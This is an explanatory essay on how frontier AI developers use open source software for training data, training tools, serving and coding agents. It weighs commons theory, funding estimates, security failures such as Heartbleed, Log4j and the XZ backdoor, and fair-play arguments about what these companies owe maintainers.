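# What Frontier AI Developers Owe the Open Source Software Their Models Depend On

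## How AI developers use open source software

Open source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share without paying, even for profit. It runs most of the web's servers and makes up much of what companies use to build artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use open source programs to train their models and open source code as training data. They also sell agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) that assemble open source components into software for customers. Many of the people who maintain those components are not paid for it. Whether the companies owe anything in return is a moral question, but the answer depends partly on what they use and how they use it.

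### Licences, maintainers and packages

A program starts as source code, text in a programming language that people can read and edit. A company that sells software usually keeps this text secret and ships only the working program. An open source project publishes the text along with a licence, the copyright holder's standing permission to use it. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the non-profit Open Source Initiative, is the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source. The licence must allow changed versions, and it must not demand a royalty from someone who sells the software as part of a larger collection. It also must not exclude any group of people or any line of work, including business. A licence that made software free for everyone except AI companies would therefore not count as open source.

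Open source licences come in two main families. A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License that covers the core of the Linux operating system, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. A company that changes a program under that licence and runs it only on its own machines therefore need not publish the changes. The stricter Affero licence extends the sharing requirement to changed versions that people use over a network.

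A maintainer keeps an open source project working by reviewing changes, fixing faults and publishing releases. Some maintainers do this as part of their paid jobs, and others do it unpaid in their spare time.

Almost every program needs other software, called its dependencies, to run. PyTorch, a toolkit for training AI models, depends on SymPy, a community-run library for doing algebra, and SymPy depends on mpmath, a smaller library for high-precision arithmetic. A standard PyTorch installation therefore includes all three, plus several others, and the user doesn't have to know their names. The files come from a package registry, a public service from which programs download open source packages. Python programmers use PyPI, JavaScript programmers use npm, and Java programmers use Maven Central.

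### One model, from data to customer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It is no longer the company's newest model, but it is a convenient example because Anthropic has published information about both its data and its tools. On topics Anthropic has not covered, OpenAI and Google have sometimes disclosed more about their own models.

AI developers begin by collecting text to train their models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and lists software code among its contents. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and some from datasets on GitHub, where many open source projects keep their code, and on Hugging Face, a similar site for models and data. Anthropic also copies web pages with its own crawler, ClaudeBot. The material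 it crawled between March 2024 and July 2026 included technical documentation and open source software.

Website owners can block Anthropic's crawler with a file called robots.txt, and Anthropic treats a block as a signal to exclude the site's future material from training. This is of limited use to maintainers who host their projects on GitHub, because GitHub controls that site's robots.txt.

The other large developers describe similar sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, public datasets that include source code, and material from the company's GPTBot crawler. The collection period goes back to about March 2013. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists publicly available code and crawled data, and Google's training summary for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, also lists software code.

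These disclosures show that the companies train on open source code, but not how much or whose. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab, grades the summaries on a scale from A+ to F. Claude Opus 5's got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra's got a C+ and a D+. A maintainer could not learn from either summary whether the model had trained on a particular project.

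Developers also use software to sort and clean the text they collect. OpenAI used Apache Spark, an open source system for processing very large datasets, to prepare the data for GPT-3. Spark belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that houses hundreds of projects. The foundation says dozens of these projects form the backbone of the AI ecosystem (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). That claim comes from a fundraising announcement and is hard to check as a whole, though OpenAI's use of Spark is one example that fits it.

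In the next stage, pre-training, a program feeds text to the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the error slightly smaller, repeating this an enormous number of times. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as the most resource-intensive stage of a model's development. For Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) lists cloud computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the software frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton. PyTorch and JAX work out which way to adjust each number and spread the arithmetic over many chips. Triton is a language for writing the small, fast programs that run on graphics chips. Engineers use all three from Python, an open source programming language. Cloud machines of this kind ordinarily run Linux, although Anthropic doesn't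 list an operating system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, gives some idea of what the tools are worth. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. OpenAI trained it with PyTorch, Triton and Flash Attention, a method that university researchers published with free code and that reduces the memory needed for one of the most compute-intensive steps. The card does not estimate the saving. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, cutting the computing for a run of that size by a tenth would save about $420,000, and the largest models take far more computing.

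Google differs somewhat in that it trained Gemini 3 Pro on chips of its own design, with JAX and an in-house system called ML Pathways. But Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, describe JAX, PyTorch and XLA as core parts of the software for those chips. XLA is an open source program that translates models into instructions for chips.

After pre-training, developers refine the model with examples and rewards. They then test these commercial products partly on bugs that volunteers found over years of work on open source projects. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test that researchers built from real bug reports and fixes in open source Python projects, including SymPy.

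Serving is the stage at which machines that hold the model compute replies to customers' questions. Anthropic has not described this layer for Opus 5 in any detail. But in September 2025 it published an account of faults in its service, and the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the code samples showed Python and JAX in use there (Willison 2025). Anthropic has also disclosed that it uses Kubernetes, an open source system for running programs across many computers.

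A chat service needs ordinary web software as well as a model, because it has to store accounts and conversations. OpenAI stores ChatGPT's in PostgreSQL, an open source database that no single company owns. According to the Stanford CS145 course page *How Postgres Handles OpenAI's 800 Million Users*, one computer accepts every change to the data, and dozens of copies answer requests to read it.

The last step takes place on the customer's side. Anthropic offers Opus 5 through Claude Code, its programming agent. Suppose a dentist asks such an agent for a web page that takes bookings. The agent writes some of the code itself, but for other parts, perhaps the calendar and the confirmation emails, it can add existing packages to the project's list of dependencies and run an installation command. A registry then delivers those packages and their own dependencies. The dentist may never learn the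 packages' names. A human programmer would install packages in much the same way, but would probably read the projects' websites while doing so.

Among other skills, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to run Python code in Jupyter, an open source notebook program. There is much less public evidence on which packages agents choose, and how often, than on training tools. Anthropic may train on coding sessions where customers allow it, so one model's choice of packages can become part of the next model's training data.

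### Three kinds of dependence

An AI developer can use the same open source project in several ways. For example, installing PyTorch in the standard way also installs SymPy. SymPy's code is public on GitHub, so it may well be in the training data too. And an agent that has to solve an equation for a customer may install the library.

AI developers run some open source software on their own computers, including PyTorch, Linux, PostgreSQL and the smaller packages these depend on. Banks and hospitals likewise run open source databases on open source operating systems. The developers depend on the software's maintainers from day to day, because if the maintainers stopped fixing security faults, the developers would have to fix them or find replacements. Running software is also plainly the use that the people who wrote open source licences had in mind.

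Training a model on open source code differs from using the software, because the program never has to run. The company gets a model that can write code, and it can charge for that model. If a project shut down, models already trained on its code would be unaffected, though later models would have less new material. Abandoned projects can be as useful for training as active ones. Programmers who published code before language models existed could not have anticipated this use, and it is disputed whether their licences cover it.

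When an AI agent selects open source packages for a customer, the customer is the one who ends up running them, and the AI developer earns its money from assembling the software. The packages' maintainers may gain a user without ever hearing from them. The AI developer also influences which packages are used, because the packages that one popular model tends to select can steer the choices of a very large number of people who have no preference about, for example, calendar packages.

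An argument that holds for one of these uses can fail for another. For example, someone might think it absurd to charge a company for running a program that its author gave away, but still object when the company trains a model on the code and sells the result.

### What AI developers supply

Open source software also depends on AI developers. Anthropic builds its models with tools that its competitors paid for. Of the three frameworks it lists for Opus 5, Google's researchers created JAX, OpenAI released Triton, and Meta started PyTorch, which it later handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared projects.

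In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) classes Google's TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers and, for most of its life, PyTorch as company-hosted projects, and studies 43 cases in which companies gave AI software to the Linux Foundation. He contrasts these projects with scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library that a community runs with public and private money. Linåker and colleagues note that researchers complained in 2007 about how little open source software existed for machine learning. Companies have since done much of the work to fill that gap. Projects as large as PyTorch can have full-time engineers, while many smaller ones have no paid staff.

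AI developers also release open models. OpenAI published the gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Google did the same with Gemma 4. vLLM, an open source project for serving models to users, announced support for Gemma 4 when it came out. Google's model reaches more people because vLLM supports it, and vLLM would have little to serve if companies released none of their models.

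Such a release still shares less than a fully open program does. As Linåker and colleagues summarise it, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI also requires the code and either the training data or detailed information about it. OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The AI Accountability Lab could not find the training summary that it believes European law requires for the models.

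Whatever an AI developer owes to open source, it owes to separate groups of people. Google can give JAX's users more than it gets from them, while taking more than it gives back from the maintainers of a small package that JAX needs. Releasing a model does nothing in particular for the maintainers of SymPy. Any claim that a company owes something has to specify which use it concerns and which people did the work.

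A claim that an AI company owes something for the open source software it uses needs a reason, because use alone does not create a debt. The company may have benefited from other people's work and owe them something in return. It may have left those people worse off and owe them compensation, whether or not it gained anything. Or it may owe nothing beyond keeping to the stated terms, because they offered their work to everyone on those terms. The question for each use, whether running the software, training on the code or having agents select packages for others, is whether it creates a moral debt and, if so, why.

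## What kind of commons open source is, and what can run out

A company that clears half of a shared forest owes something to the forest's other users because it has left them with less. Software isn't depleted this way, because every other user still has all of SymPy after an AI developer installs it or trains a model on its code. But heavy use can take up the time of the people who maintain the library and the capacity of the servers that distribute it.

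### Code, time and servers

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, which makes the good rival, and whether it is hard to keep people out. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives examples of each combination. A doughnut is a private good, because eating it uses it up and the baker can refuse to sell it. A country club can turn people away, but one member's visit takes little from another's. A sunset is a public good, because nobody can fence it off or use it up. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep farmers away from the canal and the water one farmer takes is gone for the rest.

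Here, a commons is a resource that many people use and maintain through shared rules, without a single owner or a government in charge. Hess and Ostrom distinguish common property, where a defined group may exclude outsiders, from open access, where nobody has the right to exclude anyone.

Open source code is an open-access public good. A million people can run SymPy at once, and its authors have given up the power to exclude anyone who follows the licence. The maintainers still control the official version, deciding which changes go in and who else may make such decisions. Anyone who disagrees can copy the code and start a separate version, called a fork, but will rarely take the name and the users along. So a project can be a commons even though its code is open to all. Kubernetes, which many companies develop together under published rules, is one example. A library that one person maintains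 at weekends is a public good with a single supplier, and calling it a commons suggests a community that may not exist.

The best-known argument about commons, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), does not fit code. Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds a cow gets nearly all the value of the cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. But using a software library doesn't deplete it. In *The Magic Cauldron*, the programmer Eric Raymond called open source an "inverse commons", in which the grass grows taller when animals graze on it, because some users send in fixes and new features. In the section on Hardin, *The Inverse Commons*, he accepts that this answers only the worry about overuse and doesn't explain why anyone does the work when they could wait for somebody else to do it.

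Some of what surrounds the code is rival. Hess and Ostrom distinguish ideas from artifacts (the files or books that carry ideas) and from facilities, which store the artifacts and make them available. A method for solving equations is an idea, the SymPy package file is an artifact, and PyPI is a facility. Copying the file costs SymPy nothing, but PyPI has to pay for bandwidth and staff. A company that rebuilds its software from scratch hundreds of times a day may download the same file each time. The people who run a registry could slow down or charge such a company, so they keep it open to everyone by choice.

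Maintainers' time is scarcer and harder to protect. An hour spent on one bug report can't be spent on another, yet on most projects anyone with a free account can file a report, and somebody has to read it to find out whether it is useful. A maintainer's attention is therefore much like Hardin's pasture, so the reports and downloads that AI tools generate raise a different question from the use of the code itself.

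### Ten firms and one library

Suppose ten firms use the same library, and keeping it in good order costs $100,000 a year. Good upkeep is worth $30,000 a year to each firm, or $300,000 in all. Suppose also that the benefit is proportional to the money spent, so every $10,000 is worth $3,000 to each firm. If every firm pays $10,000, each comes out $20,000 ahead. But a firm deciding on its own would be spending $10,000 to get $3,000 back.

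| The firm | The other nine | The firm's net gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| pays | all pay | $20,000 |
| does not pay | all pay | $27,000 |
| pays | none pay | −$7,000 |
| does not pay | none pay | $0 |

The firm is $7,000 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. Every firm faces the same sums, so none pays, and together they miss a net gain of $200,000 a year.

An eleventh firm could use the library without taking anything away from the other ten, and if it paid a share, everyone's share would fall to about $9,100. In Hardin's pasture, an eleventh herdsman makes everybody worse off. Economists call the pasture's problem overuse and the library's problem under-provision. Limiting grazing saves the pasture, but limiting who may run the library would not help, because the problem is that too little work is being done on it.

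Real people do somewhat better than these firms. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on commons, reviews the evidence in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). In one-off experiments where each player would earn most by giving nothing, players gave on average 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group.

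Companies also vary in how much they contribute. *Open Source as Europe's Strategic Advantage* (Osborne and Lawson, 2025) reports that 42% of organisations contribute to the open source projects they depend on, while 30% use open source and give nothing back. *Characterizing Bitcoin donations to open source software on GitHub* (2019) cites an earlier survey in which 71% of respondents said their companies expected them to use open source routinely, but only 25% said their company donated more than $1,000 a year.

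Some of this giving is self-interested. A company that keeps its changes to a library private has to reapply them to each new release. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in a Linux Foundation survey on the return from open source contributions, estimate that maintaining such private versions takes an average of 5,160 hours of work per release cycle, which costs $258,000. Contributing the changes is often cheaper for the company, but the maintainers then have to look after them.

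A library is also safer when one user gains enough from it to cover its whole cost. If one of the ten firms gained $150,000 a year from the library, it would pay the full $100,000 itself, and the other nine could use it for free without putting it at risk. JAX seems to be in a similar position, since Google needs it enough to pay for it whether or not Anthropic helps. The libraries in danger are those that are slightly useful to thousands of companies and essential to none, or whose users don't know that anything is wrong.

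### Ostrom's principles

Hardin thought that only private ownership or government control could save a shared pasture. Ostrom collected contrary cases of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their own users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared these with cases that had failed. She looked for particular rules that the successes shared but found none. She then looked for more general regularities and found eight, which she called design principles.

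| Principle | What it asks for | How open source compares |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know what the resource is and who may use it | Clear on who may change the official version; no limit on who may use it |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Those who take more put in more | A bank and a student both pay nothing |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Common for contributors, rare for users |
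| Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, watch the resource and each other | Anyone can see who changes the code; hardly anyone can see who runs it |
| Graduated sanctions | Rule-breakers face small penalties first and larger ones later | Maintainers can warn or remove contributors, but not users who keep to the licence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Quick, local and low-cost | Mailing lists and public discussion pages; a fork if all else fails |
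| Freedom to organise | Governments do not override the group's own rules | Largely met |
| Nested organisation | Small groups sit within larger ones | Met where a foundation hosts many projects |

Ostrom's principles have held up fairly well in their own field. In her 2009 chapter, she reports that a graduate student, Michael Cox, coded 33 studies that had tested them, of which 24 supported the principles moderately or highly and one strongly challenged them. But the studies covered forests, pastures, irrigation and fisheries, and Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* points out that we don't know how far the principles apply to digital goods.

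Many open source projects do well on this list if the boundary is drawn around their contributors. They publish who may approve changes, discuss disputes in the open, and can take away a contributor's right to make changes for bad behavior. An AI developer that uses a package without contributing to it is outside that boundary, so almost none of these rules apply to it.

The maintainers of a small library usually can't tell whether an AI developer is using it. Registries count downloads, but a company can download a package once and copy it to 10,000 machines. Even if the maintainers knew, they would have little leverage over the company. They could stop working, but that would hurt every other user. They could also change the licence for future versions, as the database companies MongoDB and Cockroach Labs did out of concern about cloud providers. But a licence that shut out AI companies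 would not be open source.

The principle on costs and benefits is the most relevant to what AI developers might owe. Ostrom's practical reason for it is that when some people get the benefits but bear few of the costs, the others come to see the rules as unfair and stop following them. An unpaid maintainer who sees a company making billions with the project's help may well react the same way, even though the company's use hasn't harmed the maintainer.

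Open source code should remain open to everyone. Farmers on an irrigation canal exclude outsiders because outsiders would take their water, but copying code leaves just as much for everyone else. The principles fit the rival parts of open source much better. Registry operators could limit heavy users, first with a warning, then with slower downloads, then with a block, which is close to how Ostrom's irrigators treat a farmer who takes water out of turn. A project could likewise refuse reports from accounts that have sent several false ones.

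### Makers and takers

Dries Buytaert argues in *Balancing Makers and Takers to scale and sustain Open Source* that growing projects need more rules than this. He founded Drupal, an open source system for building websites, and Acquia, a company that sells services around it. In his essay, "Makers" invest deliberately in a project, while "Takers" are companies that earn money from the project and could afford to give back but choose not to. A company can be both. Acquia is a maker of Drupal and a taker of Varnish Cache, a program that speeds up websites, which it uses heavily but does not help develop.

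In his example, a maker and a taker each have $1 million to spend on development. The maker puts half into the open source project and half into the product it sells. The taker puts $950,000 into its own competing product. The taker benefits from the maker's work on the shared code and spends almost twice as much on the features that win customers. To survive, the maker has to cut its contribution, and the project loses its main supporter.

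Buytaert models this as a game between two companies. If both contribute to the project, each earns $50. If only one does, it earns $20 and the other earns $60. If neither does, each earns $10. He calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, and concludes that neither company will contribute.

His figures don't quite support that conclusion. If the other company contributes, a selfish company will take, because it earns $60 instead of $50. But if the other company takes, the selfish company does better to contribute, because it earns $20 instead of $10. The stable result is that one company contributes and the other takes, which is unfair to the contributor but keeps the project alive. Both companies would take only if the lone contributor earned less than $10, for instance because the taker used its advantage to drive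 the contributor out of business.

To make both contribute, Buytaert imagines a central body that pays each contributor $25 and charges each taker $25, which makes contributing the better choice in every case. He admits that such a body would be expensive to run, and that judging the value of contributions would be difficult and contentious. In Drupal's mild version, its non-profit association records contributions and gives contributing companies more visibility on its website. Customers can apply pressure too. Buytaert reports that the drug company Pfizer hires only agencies that contribute to Drupal.

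Opponents of such rules reply that free users do no harm and may do good. P2P Foundation's *Anti-Rivalness of Free Software* goes further, arguing that the system as a whole gains from free riders because a small share of them will at least report a fault or ask for a useful feature. Buytaert largely agrees. He calls people who merely use the software "software free-riders" and thinks projects should welcome them, because they spread the word and some contribute later. He objects to "customer free-riders" because customers, unlike code, are rival, since someone who buys a service from one company is unlikely to buy it from another as well.

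The reply is right about users who make no demands on maintainers. It is weaker about those who ask for help, because their requests take up maintainers' time even when nothing useful comes of them. Buytaert's argument is narrower than its title suggests, as it covers only companies that compete with whoever is funding the project. An AI developer that uses PostgreSQL to store conversations is not competing with the project's funders, but one whose agent does work that a project's sponsor used to sell may be competing with that sponsor.

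### Three failures

For many years, discussions of under-provision have focused on a few security failures in software that many companies used but few paid for. The failures had different causes, and money would have helped with some more than others.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. On 7 April 2014 its developers released a fix for a fault, soon known as Heartbleed, that had been in published versions since March 2012. An attacker could send a server a short message while overstating its length, and the server would fill the gap with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that month that it received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contracts, though never over $1 million a year, and had one full-time developer.

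This is the ten-firm example on a very large scale. Many companies depended on OpenSSL, and almost none paid anything towards it. More money would have bought more review, and one of the people who found the fault was a paid engineer at Google. But paid programmers at wealthy companies make such mistakes too. Six weeks earlier, Apple had fixed a fault in its own encryption code, where a single repeated line caused its devices to skip a security check.

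Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record what they do. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a feature that let a recorded message trigger a lookup on another computer. In late November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba reported that attackers could exploit this feature, and the fault became public on 9 December. An attacker could, for example, type a particular line of text into a website's search box, and a server that recorded the text would fetch and run the attacker's program. The maintainers were volunteers. One of them, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on GitHub.

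The Apache Software Foundation, which houses Log4j, had money from large corporate sponsors, but by policy it does not pay people to write its projects' code. Larger donations to the foundation would therefore not have paid for anyone to look at the feature. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case in 2022, thought a security audit in 2013 could have caught the problem, but noted that the volunteers lacked the resources for one.

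Much of the damage, however, came after the maintainers had published a fix. Companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j, often because it was a dependency of a dependency. According to the board, one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Paying the maintainers would not have helped users find Log4j faster, but better records of their own software would have.

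The third case was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it alone. In 2022, when strangers complained about slow releases, he reminded them that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021, and Collin gradually handed over more of the work. In February 2024 a new release contained hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, exposed it on 29 March after investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then the code had reached test versions of some Linux systems, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

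The xz project, often cited as proof that maintainers need money, needed a second person whom others had reason to trust, and a salary is only one way of getting one. Collin could certainly have used help, but the attacker, Jia Tan, offered exactly that. A fund that wanted to support the project in 2023 might well have sent its grant to Jia Tan, by then its most active contributor. An engineer whose employer pays for work on open source found the backdoor.

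### What the estimates measure

Maintainers like Collin are common. Tidelift, which sold support for open source packages and shared the fees with maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024, and 60% said they were not paid for the work. Tidelift had an interest in that result, and maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey also didn't account for how important each maintainer's software was, so it doesn't show how much of the software that AI developers run depends on unpaid people.

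The usual figure for what organisations give to open source is $7.7 billion a year, from the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* by Sam Boysel of Harvard and nine co-authors from GitHub, the Linux Foundation and several universities. TechRadar's *Open source software is now a multi-billion dollar industry* reports that 501 respondents gave a combined $1.7 billion. *Opinionated summary of the 2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, on the forum of the Indian group FOSS United, attributes the same $1.7 billion to 159 respondents, perhaps because many skipped the questions about money. The researchers scaled this up to all organisations that contribute to open source, using public records of code changes on GitHub and correcting for large contributors being more likely to answer.

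If the count of 159 respondents is right, the average respondent gave almost $11 million a year. The median was about $520,000, so a few very large contributors account for most of the total.

Staff time makes up 86% of the $7.7 billion, and that includes time employees spend on projects their own company controls. The remaining 14%, a little over $1 billion, is cash. In the survey, 57% of the cash went to contractors, 16% to foundations and 4% to communities. If that split holds for the whole estimate, about $460 million a year goes to recipients other than contractors, and only part of that reaches the maintainers of small packages. So $7.7 billion is a reasonable measure of company involvement in open source, but we can't tell much from it about whether anyone is paying for libraries like mpmath.

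A much larger number, $8.8 trillion, often appears in arguments that companies should pay. It comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Economists usually value a good by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, which doesn't work when the price is zero. The paper instead uses two sets of records, which The Decoder describes, one of open source code inside companies' products and one of the code that runs on their websites. It estimates that writing every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. Multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it gives $8.8 trillion, which is what companies would spend if each had to write every package it uses.

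In the abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes, they add that without open source firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if open source disappeared, somebody would write each package once and sell it to the rest. The original study includes a similar calculation in an appendix, which gives $177 million, about 50,000 times less than its main estimate. That figure looks too low, since it is only a small fraction of the $4.15 billion that writing the packages would cost. But the size of the gap shows that the total depends almost entirely on what one assumes would happen without open source. When Boysel and Lawson asked organisations what they would do without it, 53% said they would buy alternatives and 51% said they would write their own code.

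Smaller choices also change the total. Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, mostly because of different assumptions about programmers' wages. Heise's *Harvard study* reports that more than $5 trillion comes from packages written in Go. Python, which AI engineers use far more, accounts for only $55 million of the cost of writing the packages once.

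Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not establish what anyone owes, because it measures what users save, which is rarely what they should pay. Tap water is worth a fortune to someone who would otherwise die of thirst, but a fair water bill covers the pipes and the people who look after them. The $8.8 trillion also counts each package again for every company that uses it, although the maintainers did the work once. If a thousand more companies install a library, the estimate rises by a thousand times the cost of writing it, while the maintainers may have no more to do than before.

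The cost of maintaining the software would be a better starting point for working out what AI developers owe, and neither the $7.7 billion nor the $8.8 trillion measures that cost. The larger figure covers every kind of company, and its data stop at the end of 2020, before coding agents existed. It also leaves out whatever AI developers gain from training on the code.

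## Whether fair play requires those who benefit to contribute

Knowing what open source costs to maintain would help an AI developer calculate its share of the cost, but would not show that it owes one. A common argument for such a debt is that the company unfairly benefits from other people's work while leaving the work to them. Philosophers have developed this complaint into the principle of fair play, or principle of fairness, which holds that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens. They have used it mostly to explain why citizens should obey the law and pay taxes, but software differs from a state in ways that matter to the argument.

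### The principle and the argument

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955. When people give up some freedom to follow the rules of a joint enterprise, they acquire a right that those who benefit should follow the rules too. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, illustrates the idea with farmers who take turns standing guard against bandits. On Hart's view, a farmer who sleeps safely while his neighbours keep watch but skips his own turn wrongs them, because he owes it to them to stand guard too.

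John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which Simmons quotes alongside Hart's in *The Principle of Fair Play*. Rawls imagines a just scheme that benefits its members but works only if nearly all of them cooperate. Cooperating requires some sacrifice from each member, and one who shirks can still enjoy the benefits. Rawls says anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme must do their part, whereas Hart had required only that a person benefit. Simmons shows why the change matters with the example of someone who benefits without accepting anything, because a mad doctor kidnaps them and injects a drug that makes them stronger and cleverer.

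Applied to AI companies, the argument goes like this:

1. Open source is a cooperative scheme.
2. The people who take part in it bear burdens to produce its benefits.
3. AI developers knowingly accept those benefits.
4. Whoever knowingly accepts the benefits of a cooperative scheme owes a fair share of its burdens.
5. So AI developers owe a fair share of the burdens of open source.

The fair play argument fits software because it does not assume that AI developers harm anyone, and copying SymPy leaves just as much for everyone else. It does assume that a company can have a duty of fair play. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that corporations and governments can, and there is no obvious reason to exempt them from a duty that binds an individual farmer.

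### Benefits that AI developers go and get

The best-known objections to fair play come from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake* (Koltonski 2016) retells one in which the 365 residents of a neighbourhood find an old public address system and decide to broadcast music and funny stories on it, each running it for one assigned day a year. One resident has enjoyed the programmes for 138 days when her turn comes. Nozick thinks she need not give up her day, because she never asked for the broadcasts. He also imagines gangs who throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this case as a parody of Hart's principle. If Hart were right, anyone could put others in debt by doing them a favour.

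Anthropic's engineers looked for a training framework, chose PyTorch and installed it. That fits Simmons's account of accepting a benefit. According to Koltonski, Simmons counts a benefit as accepted if a person tried to get it and succeeded, or took it "willingly and knowingly". In Simmons's example, some villagers dig and maintain a well together. A neighbour who refuses to join them but sneaks out at night to draw water has accepted the benefit and owes a share of the upkeep.

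Philosophers have argued for decades about whether merely receiving a benefit can create a debt, but that dispute is fairly easy to set aside for AI developers because they seek out the software they use. Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, gives the example of parents who take turns looking after one another's children in a park, and a mother who drops hers off every morning but never takes a turn. Song thinks a debt of fairness always requires acceptance, and the mother has clearly accepted the childcare because she has to go out of her way to get it.

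Nozick would still object, because he thought a person must consent to the duty as well as to the benefit. An AI developer has agreed only to the software's licence. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) replies with the example of a railway that sells tickets from machines and has no barriers. A passenger who walks past the machine and boards has given every sign of not agreeing to pay, yet still owes the fare. That seems right, so a debt can arise without consent. The analogy is imperfect, though, because an open source project has no fare.

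Companies may also not know what software they are using. An engineer who installs PyTorch may not know that mpmath comes with it. Song thinks people can still be responsible for ignorance they could easily have avoided, and a company can list every package on its machines. Koltonski describes a man whose house draws water from a system his neighbours maintain. He is always out or asleep when they call, and a dog takes every notice they leave. Koltonski thinks the man owes a share but has an excuse until someone tells him. The dentist whose booking page contains packages chosen by an agent is in much the same position. The agent's developer is not, because its business depends on having free packages for the agent to install.

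The fair play principle is harder to apply to training on code. AI developers seek out the code, so they accept it in the ordinary sense. But Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, argues that a person owes something only for the benefits that a scheme's members were trying to produce. In his example, fishermen agree to stop polluting a lake and to share the cost of cleaning it, and one refuses. If he then finds treasure inside a fish, the others can complain that he is getting healthy fish without helping, but they have no claim to a share of the treasure. The people who built SymPy were trying to make a good algebra library, and for most of its history none of them could have been trying to produce training data.

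Koltonski judges what people owe by how they use a benefit, not by what its producers intended. In another of his examples, neighbours put on weekly concerts, and the head of a research firm invites job candidates to dinner on concert nights to impress them. He thinks she owes a share of the cost, while a man who only hears the music on his usual evening walk owes nothing. On that view, an AI developer owes something for the code it trains on, whatever the programmers intended. Training falls between the treasure and the concerts, since open source programmers did mean other people to read and learn from their code, though hardly on this scale.

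### Whether there is a scheme, and whether it has a rule

Open source as a whole is too loose to be a scheme. SymPy's contributors have no joint undertaking with PostgreSQL's, and many have never heard of one another. Individual projects are better candidates. Finley uses Simmons's definition, on which members of a scheme make sacrifices for shared goals while relying, with good reason, on others to do the same. The companies that develop Kubernetes together fit this definition well.

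Hart's principle of fair play does not fit a programmer who publishes a library alone, because Hart wrote about groups and a lone author does not rely on others to do their share. Finley argues that the principle does not require cooperation, and Cullity's version does not require it either. If one owner had dug the well instead of a group, a stranger who took the water would still seem to owe something. Tosi agrees, but thinks the reason is that the water belongs to the owner. An author who publishes under an open source licence has given up the power to object to people taking copies, so this explanation does not support a similar claim by the author.

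Even a scheme with many members must have something its beneficiaries are required to do. For Tosi, playing fair means following the scheme's own rules, just as keeping an agreement means doing what it says. A rule exists only if people treat breaking it as grounds for blame, and the people it applies to must be able to find out about it. On this view, a beneficiary who breaks no rule does not act unfairly, though they may be ungrateful.

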